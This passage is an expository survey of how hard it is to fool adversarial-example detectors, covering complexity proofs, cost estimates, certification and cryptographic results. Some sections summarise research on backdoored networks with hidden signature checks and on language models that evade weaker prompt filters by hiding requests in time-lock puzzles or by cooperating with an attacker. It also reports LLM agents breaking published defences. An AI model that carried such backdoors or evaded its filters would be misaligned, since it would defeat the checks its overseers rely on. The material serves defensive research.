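| Pixel value | u | v | Answer for "exactly one" | Answer for "u and v" |
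|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and ¼ | false | false | 0 | 0 |
| Between ¼ and ½ | false | true | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly ½ | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Between ½ and ¾ | true | false | 1 | 0 |
| Between ¾ and 1 | true | true | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly ¼ or ¾, at most 0, or at least 1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The original gets the answer 1, so the attacker needs a pixel value that gets the answer 0, with no value within 0.3 of it that gets the answer 1. The value ½ always gets the answer 1, so the attacker has to stay below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the choice between these two ranges sets u. From any point in either range, the search can reach values where v is true and values where v is false.

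With "u and v", the attacker moves the pixel to 0. The answer is 0 for every value from −0.3 to 0.3, so the detector accepts the input. With "exactly one", the same move fails because the search reaches 0.3, where u is false, v is true and the answer is 1. Moving to 1 fails too, since the search reaches 0.7. No attack exists for this formula, although the undefended classifier would be easy to attack.

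With n pixels, the attacker has 2ⁿ ways to set the u's. It needs one that makes the formula false for every setting of the v's the search could try, which is the "there exists, for all" form that defines Σ₂ᵖ.

During training, the designer's problem of finding robust weights is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while the attacker's problem is NP-complete. Running exact Counter-Attack reverses this, so the defender's problem is NP-complete and the attacker's is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

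An earlier version of the theorem, in Marro's thesis, made the stronger claim that attacking within the detector's own radius is Σ₂ᵖ-complete against a detector whose search and buffer both run in polynomial time. This can't be right unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, because anyone given a successful x' could check it in polynomial time by running the classifier and the detector, which puts the problem in NP. The proof also uses a negative buffer, although the thesis defines buffers as zero or more, and it counts an attack as successful even when x' keeps the original's label. The 2023 paper drops the buffer, requires a different label and assumes an exact search.

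### Asymmetry 8 and the size of the gap

Marro also gives a less formal reason to expect the attacker to have more work. In Asymmetry 8, he argues that running Counter-Attack is a relaxation of the problem of fooling it, meaning a version with fewer conditions. For each candidate, the attacker must check whether the detector's search would fail, as well as whether the candidate meets the conditions on the label and the radius. If the detector takes f steps per input and the attacker tests g candidates, the attack takes about f × g steps.

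This multiplies the attacker's work only if g has to be large. Marro acknowledges that an attack designed around the defence's structure might need far fewer candidates. Tramèr and colleagues designed such an attack against Yu and colleagues' detector, using a binary search that replaced a thousand runs of the detector with a handful.

For exact Counter-Attack, the Σ₂ᵖ result gives a lower bound on g in the worst case. If a polynomial number of detector runs, plus a polynomial amount of other work, could always decide whether an attack exists, the conjecture about the hierarchy would be false.

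However, Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking a classifier is at most one level harder than running it, because the attack only adds one more "is there an x'" in front of the classifier's own problem. If a defended model runs in polynomial time, attacking it is therefore in NP. To force the attacker up to Σ₂ᵖ, the defender has to solve an NP-complete problem for every input.

This matters for any detector that people could run on a large network. Suppose a detector uses a deterministic heuristic search that takes 1,000 passes through the network. Anyone given a candidate x' can check in about 1,000 passes whether it gets past the detector, so fooling this detector is an NP problem, and the Σ₂ᵖ theorem doesn't apply to it. Membership in NP is only an upper limit on the difficulty, and fooling a particular heuristic may be much easier. In the earlier example on a line, the attacker only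 had to move the input past the peak at 0.8.

### How much the theorem supports

A Σ₂ᵖ-completeness proof rules out a method that is fast for every network, every original and every pair of radii, but there may still be a fast method for the network an attacker cares about. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and networks trained on photographs may be easier to attack. The defender's problem may also be easier on those networks, so the theorem compares two worst cases that need not arise together.

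Hardness on typical inputs would help a defender much more, but some results count against it. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved what they call strong barriers to making classifiers resist polynomial-time attacks in some natural settings.

Marro and Lombardi expect fooling the detector to be easy in practice when ε' is much larger than ε. In their construction with ε = 0.3, for example, an attacker allowed a change of 0.8 instead of 0.5 can move every pixel from ½ to −0.3. The detector then searches pixel values from −0.6 to 0, all of which get the answer 0. It therefore accepts the input whatever the formula is, so the attacker doesn't need to solve the formula.

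#### The original would already have been flagged

The reduction has a more basic limitation, which Marro and Lombardi don't discuss. The detector flags the original before anyone has changed it. In the table, the original pixel value of ½ gets the answer 1 and the value ¼ gets the answer 0, and these values are only 0.25 apart, which is within the detector's radius of 0.3.

This is true of every case that the reduction produces. The proof requires ε to lie between ¼ and ½, and moving all the pixels from ½ to ¼ always changes the answer. The theorem therefore shows that it is hard to turn a flagged input into an accepted one with a different label. An attacker might want to do that, but the more common worry is that someone will alter a genuine input that the system already accepts.

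The midpoint argument rules out attacks of up to 2ε on originals that the detector accepts, as long as the midpoint is a valid input. The attacker's radius in the reduction is ½, which is less than 2ε because ε is above ¼. Only flagged originals can therefore be attacked in this construction.

Marro and Lombardi extend the theorem to other norms with a different network. There, ε lies between ⅛ and ¼, so the attacker's radius is more than 2ε and the midpoint argument is inconclusive. But the original is still flagged whenever an attack exists. If some choice of the u's makes the formula false for all v's, moving each pixel very slightly off ½, towards the side that stands for the right value of u, already gives the answer 0. The original is therefore almost on the decision boundary.

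So neither construction shows that fooling the detector is hard when the attacker starts from an input the detector accepts. For radii above 2ε, that claim needs a separate proof.

A small change to the second network appears to provide one under L∞, although nobody seems to have published it. The change adds a pixel t that starts at 0 and makes the network answer 1 whenever t is at most ε. Every input within ε of the original then gets the answer 1, so the detector accepts the original. To succeed, the attacker must raise t above 2ε, where the detector's search cannot lower it to ε. The other pixels then pose the same problem as before, with "there is" ranging over the attacker's choices and "for all" over the search's.

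If this argument is right, an accepted original is completely protected against changes of up to 2ε, and fooling the detector with larger changes is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. That would leave the defender better off than the published theorem describes, though it would still depend on an exact search, and the hardness beyond 2ε would be worst-case only.

### Real-valued inputs and weights

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies eight questions about neural network security in the same hierarchy. The preprint doesn't cite Marro and Lombardi, but it helps show which of their assumptions matter.

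One of these is finite precision, which Marro and Lombardi use to guarantee that an attacker's x' is short enough to write down and check. Wurm shows that the upper limits on difficulty hold without it. The calculation inside a ReLU network with rational weights can be written as linear conditions, a few for each unit. A question about the network's inputs then becomes a statement about linear inequalities, and a 1985 theorem by Sontag places such statements at the level of the polynomial hierarchy given by their alternations of "there is" and "for all". Distance limits in L∞ are also linear, so fooling exact Counter-Attack is no harder than Σ₂ᵖ even if pixels can take any real value.

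A proof that a problem is hard for discrete inputs may not hold for real-valued ones. Wurm's example is a backdoor, a patch of pixels that forces a network to give a particular label whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a network has one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if each pixel of the patch must take a value from a finite list. The proof fails if the pixels can take any real value. In the network that Wurm constructs, setting a patch pixel to exactly ½ makes both "u" and "not u" false, so "u or not u" comes out false, although it should be true for either choice of u. Whether the real-valued problem is equally hard remains open.

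Marro and Lombardi remark that their hardness results for finite-precision inputs also apply to more general input spaces. This is true if finite precision is one of the cases allowed, but it does not automatically follow if every input is continuous. For example, with μ = 0.1 as before, a pixel at 0.55 makes the step function return 0.5, which is neither true nor false. This hardly matters in practice, because computers store both images and search results with finite precision.

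Another problem Wurm studies is almost the same as fooling exact Counter-Attack. The problem is to decide whether every input in some region has a differently classified input within ε. The answer is no exactly when the region contains a locally robust input. The attacker is looking for such an input, but also needs it to have a new label. Wurm proves that the problem is in the second level of the hierarchy but leaves open whether it is hard for that level.

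For finite-precision inputs under L∞, Marro and Lombardi's first Counter-Attack construction seems to answer this. Any pixel value between 0 and 1 is within ¼ of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and moving every pixel to one of these values gives the answer 0. Every input in the region is therefore within ε of an input with the answer 0, so a locally robust input must itself have the answer 0. The attacker already needs this label, so the extra condition makes no difference.

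Wurm's results also limit the theorem about finding robust weights. A network's conditions are linear in its inputs when the weights are fixed, but if the weights are also unknown, the conditions contain products of unknowns, because each weight multiplies the output of a unit. Wurm considers repairing a network by changing at most k of its weights so that it behaves as required on all inputs. This problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if the weights come from a finite grid, but if they can be any real numbers, Wurm only places it in ∃∀ℝ, a class in a separate hierarchy for statements about polynomial equations and inequalities.

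The effect appears even in networks with no ReLUs, where each unit just adds up its weighted inputs. With fixed weights, the standard verification problems for these networks are in P. Wurm proves that if the weights can vary, even within very narrow ranges, determining whether the network can produce a forbidden output becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

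Marro and Lombardi's result on training therefore holds for weights of limited precision, and their proof uses only the values 0 and 1. Their result on fooling Counter-Attack doesn't have this limitation, because the attack and the detector's search both vary only the input, not the weights.

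## Can a computational gap protect a defender in practice?

A computational gap protects a defender in practice if each successful attack costs more than the attacker gains from it. Marro calls such a defence "computationally robust". He proposes this as the goal for heuristic defences because he believes that an attacker with enough computation can fool any of them, in the worst case by trying every input within the radius. This is slightly too strong, since the defender's heuristic search might happen to be accurate at every input the attacker can reach, but the defender can't count on that.

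Marro aims to make attacking as hard as possible compared with defending. He doesn't estimate what an attack is worth, because that depends on the application. The worst-case theorems measure the difference in difficulty, but they don't give the price of any particular attack. His rougher estimate, which multiplies the number of candidates the attacker tests by the computation needed to run the detector on each, is easier to convert into money.

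### What each side pays

All the figures in this example are invented. A million passes through the network cost $1, the detector uses 1,000 passes per input, and the service receives a million inputs a day. Classifying them costs $1 a day, and running the detector costs another $1,000. An attacker who tests 10,000 candidates on a private copy of the detector uses 10 million passes, which cost $10. If a success is worth $1,000, the defence is far from computationally robust.

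| Situation | Defender's daily cost | Attacker's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | $10 |
| The detector searches 100 times longer | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| The attacker needs 100 times as many candidates | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The attacker needs only 10 candidates | $1,000 | $0.01 |

A longer search multiplies the defender's and the attacker's computation by the same factor, so it improves the defender's relative position only if it also makes the distance estimates more accurate. In UG100, the slow settings were hardly more accurate than the fast ones. The defender gains much more by forcing the attacker to test more candidates, for instance with a more varied pool of searches. But nobody has proved a minimum number of candidates that an attacker must test against a heuristic detector. The last row of the table is realistic, since Tramèr and colleagues needed only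 a handful of detector runs per attempt against Yu and colleagues' detector.

The defender also uses compute on every input, altered or not, while the attacker uses it only on attacks. At the starting point, attackers would have to succeed 100 times a day to use as much compute as the defender.

A fast lower bound on the distance could reduce the defender's cost without helping the attacker, because every adversarial example within ε of the boundary would still have to get past the full search. Suppose the bound takes as much compute as 10 passes and proves that 90% of inputs are more than ε from the boundary. The detector then runs its full search only on the other 100,000 inputs, and the daily cost falls from $1,000 to $110. But the saving depends on how robust the classifier is. On the UG100 network whose images all lay within about 0.03 of the boundary, a lower bound would clear none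 of those images at a radius of 8/255.

### Spreading the cost over many attacks

Someone also has to devise the attack. If that takes $5,000 of an expert's time and each success then adds $10, the first success costs $5,010, but 1,000 successes cost an average of $15 each. The same defence might therefore deter someone who needs one adversarial example but not a criminal group that can use thousands.

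An attacker may also be able to reuse the adversarial example itself. A detector without randomness returns the same result for the same input each time, so an input that cost $10 to find costs 10 cents per use if the attacker submits it 100 times. Checking inputs against a record of past ones would stop exact repeats on one service, but not on another service that runs the same model.

Adversarial examples can also work against models other than the ones they were built against. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that they transfer better when the attacker builds them against more stand-in models at once, and reports success rates above 90%. Each extra stand-in adds computation, but the attacker only has to build an example once to use it against many targets. These attacks aimed to cause wrong labels, and nobody appears to have tested whether an input that misleads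 one detector's distance search also misleads another's.

### How far can a defender afford proof?

Exact Counter-Attack would leave no errors for the attacker to find within the radius, but it takes far more computation than a heuristic. UG100 took roughly one core-hour for each pair of image and network, and its networks were tiny. At that rate, checking a million images a day would occupy about 42,000 processor cores.

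Lower bounds take less computation. One way to compute them is to track the range of values each unit in the network can take. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2a − b outputs a value between 0.5 and 1.1. The solver repeats this for each layer, and if the final ranges leave only one possible label, every input within the radius gets that label. The ranges tend to be too wide, because the calculation ignores many of the ways the units' values depend on each other.

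In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) report that these methods need more time and memory as the model grows, and that models of practical interest usually require further approximations. They consider the methods infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. They call the methods "exact" because the guarantee is certain, but unlike an exact attack, the methods don't find the nearest input with a different answer.

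Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. That label can't change within an L2 distance of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the next most common, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, r is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. For a CIFAR10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, this covers L∞ changes of only about 3/255.

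The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the defender has to use the vote as the classifier. It also has a small chance of error, because the system estimates the probabilities from samples. Smoothing needs many passes, but they can run in parallel. Apart from that chance of error, a detector that accepts only inputs with r above ε is safe against changes within the radius however much computation the attacker has, so its security doesn't depend on a computational gap.

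Cullen and colleagues nevertheless argue that certificates can give users a false sense of security, since altered and mislabelled inputs can have them too. In their example, a classifier gives every input the same label with a probability of 75%, so every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable warning these methods can give.

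A detector of this kind acts on the absence of a certificate. If the attacker stays within ε, the symmetry argument also answers part of Cullen and colleagues' objection, because an input with a large enough certificate can't have come from an original with a different answer. The objection remains strong for larger changes and for rotations, which can be large in any of the usual norms even when a person barely notices them. Cullen and colleagues also advise showing certificates only to trusted users, since attackers can use them to guide a search. A Counter-Attack system should likewise not report its distance estimates.

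### Why cryptography needs typical cases to be hard

A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in almost every instance. Such a problem is useless for encryption, because users choose their keys at random and nearly all of them would be weak.

Some whole numbers are extremely hard to factor, for instance, but half of all whole numbers are even, so a key chosen at random from them would often have an obvious factor. RSA, a widely used encryption system, instead multiplies two large random primes. Cryptographers believe nearly every number made this way is hard to factor.

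A defender running Counter-Attack can't choose a hard case like this, because the network comes from training on photographs. The attacker may also be free to choose which photograph to alter, so one easy original may be enough. Cryptographers can widen the gap by adding one bit to a secret key, which doubles the work of trying every key but hardly affects the people who have it. But a detector that doubles its search also doubles its own computation.

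Computational hardness can even work against the defender. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) cites work by Bubeck and colleagues on learning tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient method can find it.

### Signing the inputs

The same review describes the theorem by Garg and colleagues (2020) mentioned earlier, which favours the defender. They used digital signatures to build classifiers that withstand all polynomial-time attackers on tasks where no classifier could withstand an attacker with unlimited computation.

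A camera that signs its photographs illustrates the idea. It uses a secret key to compute a signature from the pixels, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature in a tiny fraction of a second. If an attacker changes one pixel, the signature no longer matches and the system refuses the photograph. An attacker with unlimited computation could forge a signature by trying every possible one, but this would take a real attacker far too long.

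A defender wants this kind of gap, but it comes from the signature rather than from anything about images or classifiers. Even when people can sign their photographs, resizing or compressing one invalidates an ordinary signature. A signature also shows only that nobody has changed the pixels since the camera recorded them, so a camera will still sign a photograph of a road sign that has a misleading sticker on it.

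Signatures can also help an attacker. Gluch and Goldwasser cite a 2022 construction in which a dishonest trainer hides a signature check inside a neural network. The trainer can then get a wrong answer for any input by slightly changing it to include a valid signature, and someone who can only query the network cannot detect the hidden check.

### Detection and mitigation on limited budgets

Gluch and Goldwasser ask whether detecting adversarial inputs is easier than mitigating them, which means answering them correctly. Tramèr's comparison of detection and classification ignored computing time, but theirs limits both sides to polynomial time. It works in three rounds:

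1. The defender trains a model f and sends it to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends back one or more inputs.
3. A detecting defender accepts f's answers or flags the inputs. A mitigating defender can also replace f's answers with new ones.

The attacker can send any inputs, with no limit on perturbation radius. The defence has to be accurate on ordinary inputs and rarely flag them. Against any polynomial-time attacker, it must almost always either flag the attacker's inputs or keep its error rate on them low.

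Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a classification task allows defence by detection exactly when it allows defence by mitigation. A detector is already a mitigator, since it can return f's answer along with its flag. The defender can turn a mitigator into a detector by comparing its label with f's and flagging the input if they differ. Each input has only one correct label, so the labels differ whenever f is wrong and the mitigator is right. This conversion needs hardly any extra computation or data, whereas Tramèr's could require an intractable search.

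The comparison fails for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which each question has a hidden difficulty level. A valid answer to a question at level k is a question at level k + √k or higher, with √k rounded down. Starting at level 100, a model's answers might reach levels 110, 120 and 130.

A model trained on K examples can only answer questions up to roughly level K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it until it fails, which takes about √K rounds, and then sends it an encrypted version of the question it failed on. The encryption hides the level, so a detector can't tell this question from an ordinary one, even if it has far more examples than the model was trained on. But a mitigator can answer the question with about √K fresh examples, or around 1,000 if K is a million (ignoring constant factors). The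 proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, and the task is artificial.

In October 2026, Gluch and Goldwasser revised the paper with Struss as *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. The new version proves that, for every classification task a computer can learn, at least one of these exists:

- an attack of size about S that beats every defender much smaller than √S
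- a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S

Size here means the amount of computation, so if S is 10¹², the weaker side has well under a million steps. "Beats" means the defender can neither answer the inputs correctly nor distinguish them from ordinary ones.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which the defender's score is the chance of labelling the attacker's inputs correctly plus its success in telling them from ordinary inputs. If the best achievable score is low, the attacker has a strategy that works against all small defenders. If it is high, the defender has one that works against all small attackers. In either case, a mixture of a few simple strategies is nearly optimal, so the winner needs only around S computation.

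So a large enough advantage in computation can decide the outcome, but which side can use it depends on the task. The theorem doesn't determine who wins when the two budgets are similar. It is also less useful to defenders than it looks, because a defence may need the larger budget for every input it receives.

Gluch and colleagues give an example of an attack that needs very little computation. Each input consists of a public key, a bit in plain text, and an encrypted bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit. In ordinary inputs the two bits are equal, so a classifier can get every label right by reading the plain one. The attacker chooses the two bits independently, so the plain bit is wrong half the time. The attacker only has to encrypt one bit, but a defender can't notice the change without breaking the encryption. Gluch and colleagues also show that anyone can add such a component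 to any learning task without changing the labels of ordinary inputs. As far as anyone knows, natural photographs contain no such component.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that screens prompts for a language model its users don't trust. The filter may have learned from querying the model but can't see its weights, and it has less computation than the model. They argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary and would raise the question of who makes sure the filter itself is safe.

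Their main theorem shows that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a modified model and a second source of prompts that makes it produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even on many processors at once.

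In the standard puzzle, the solver squares a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. For n = 77 and a starting value of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. But someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that ten squarings give the same result as raising 2 to the fourth power, which takes only two squarings. With large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut takes far less time.

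In the proof, the second source hides a request inside such a puzzle, which the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. In the version from an MIT course that Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) recorded in *Lecture 18*, a model that runs for t steps can evade any filter limited to far fewer than t^ε sequential steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the radius. If ε were ½ and t were 10¹², the theorem would cover filters with far fewer than a million steps. A filter only slightly faster than the model could still work.

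Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters but need stronger assumptions. If the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, no polynomial-time prompt filter can detect the harmful prompts. Filters that check the model's output can also fail, even when they can use more computation than the model, but the theorem that shows this assumes a kind of harm that nobody can measure directly.

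Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but they regard the results as a warning because attackers have exploited weaknesses in other systems that once looked equally artificial. Marinov and Fitzgerald emphasise that the main theorem requires someone to build a malicious model, so it doesn't show that attackers can get past the filters on an honestly trained one.

The theorem about weak filters doesn't apply to Counter-Attack, because its detector can see the classifier's weights and runs the classifier hundreds or thousands of times per input. That protection would disappear if the defender replaced this computationally intensive search with a small, fast network that predicts the distance. Tests of language models also suggest that extra computation when answering often makes safeguards harder to evade, though attackers who can see or disrupt the model's reasoning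 can reduce or reverse the benefit.

### Is it getting cheaper to devise attacks?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues said that researchers couldn't automate defence-aware attacks, because each defence needed an attack tailored to it. Tailoring an attack took an expert's time, which gave some protection to defences that few people had a reason to study. AI agents that can read a paper, inspect the code and write an attack could remove much of that protection.

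*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can break published defences against adversarial examples, along with simplified versions written as exercises. An agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The gap between the exercises and the real defences suggests that research code was a major obstacle, in addition to the difficulty of finding the right attack.

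These results are from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so current agents could probably achieve much higher success rates. Even the older rates could lower an attacker's costs. Suppose, again with invented prices, that each attempt costs $20 and succeeds against 13% of defences. An attacker who doesn't mind which defence fails would pay about $154 for each one broken, compared with $5,000 for the expert. An attacker with one particular target may still need the expert, because a defence beyond the agent's abilities could withstand repeated attempts.

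Defenders can run the same agents on a detector before releasing it and fix whatever the agents find. If the agents find nothing, a better agent may still succeed later, and the attacker can wait for one.
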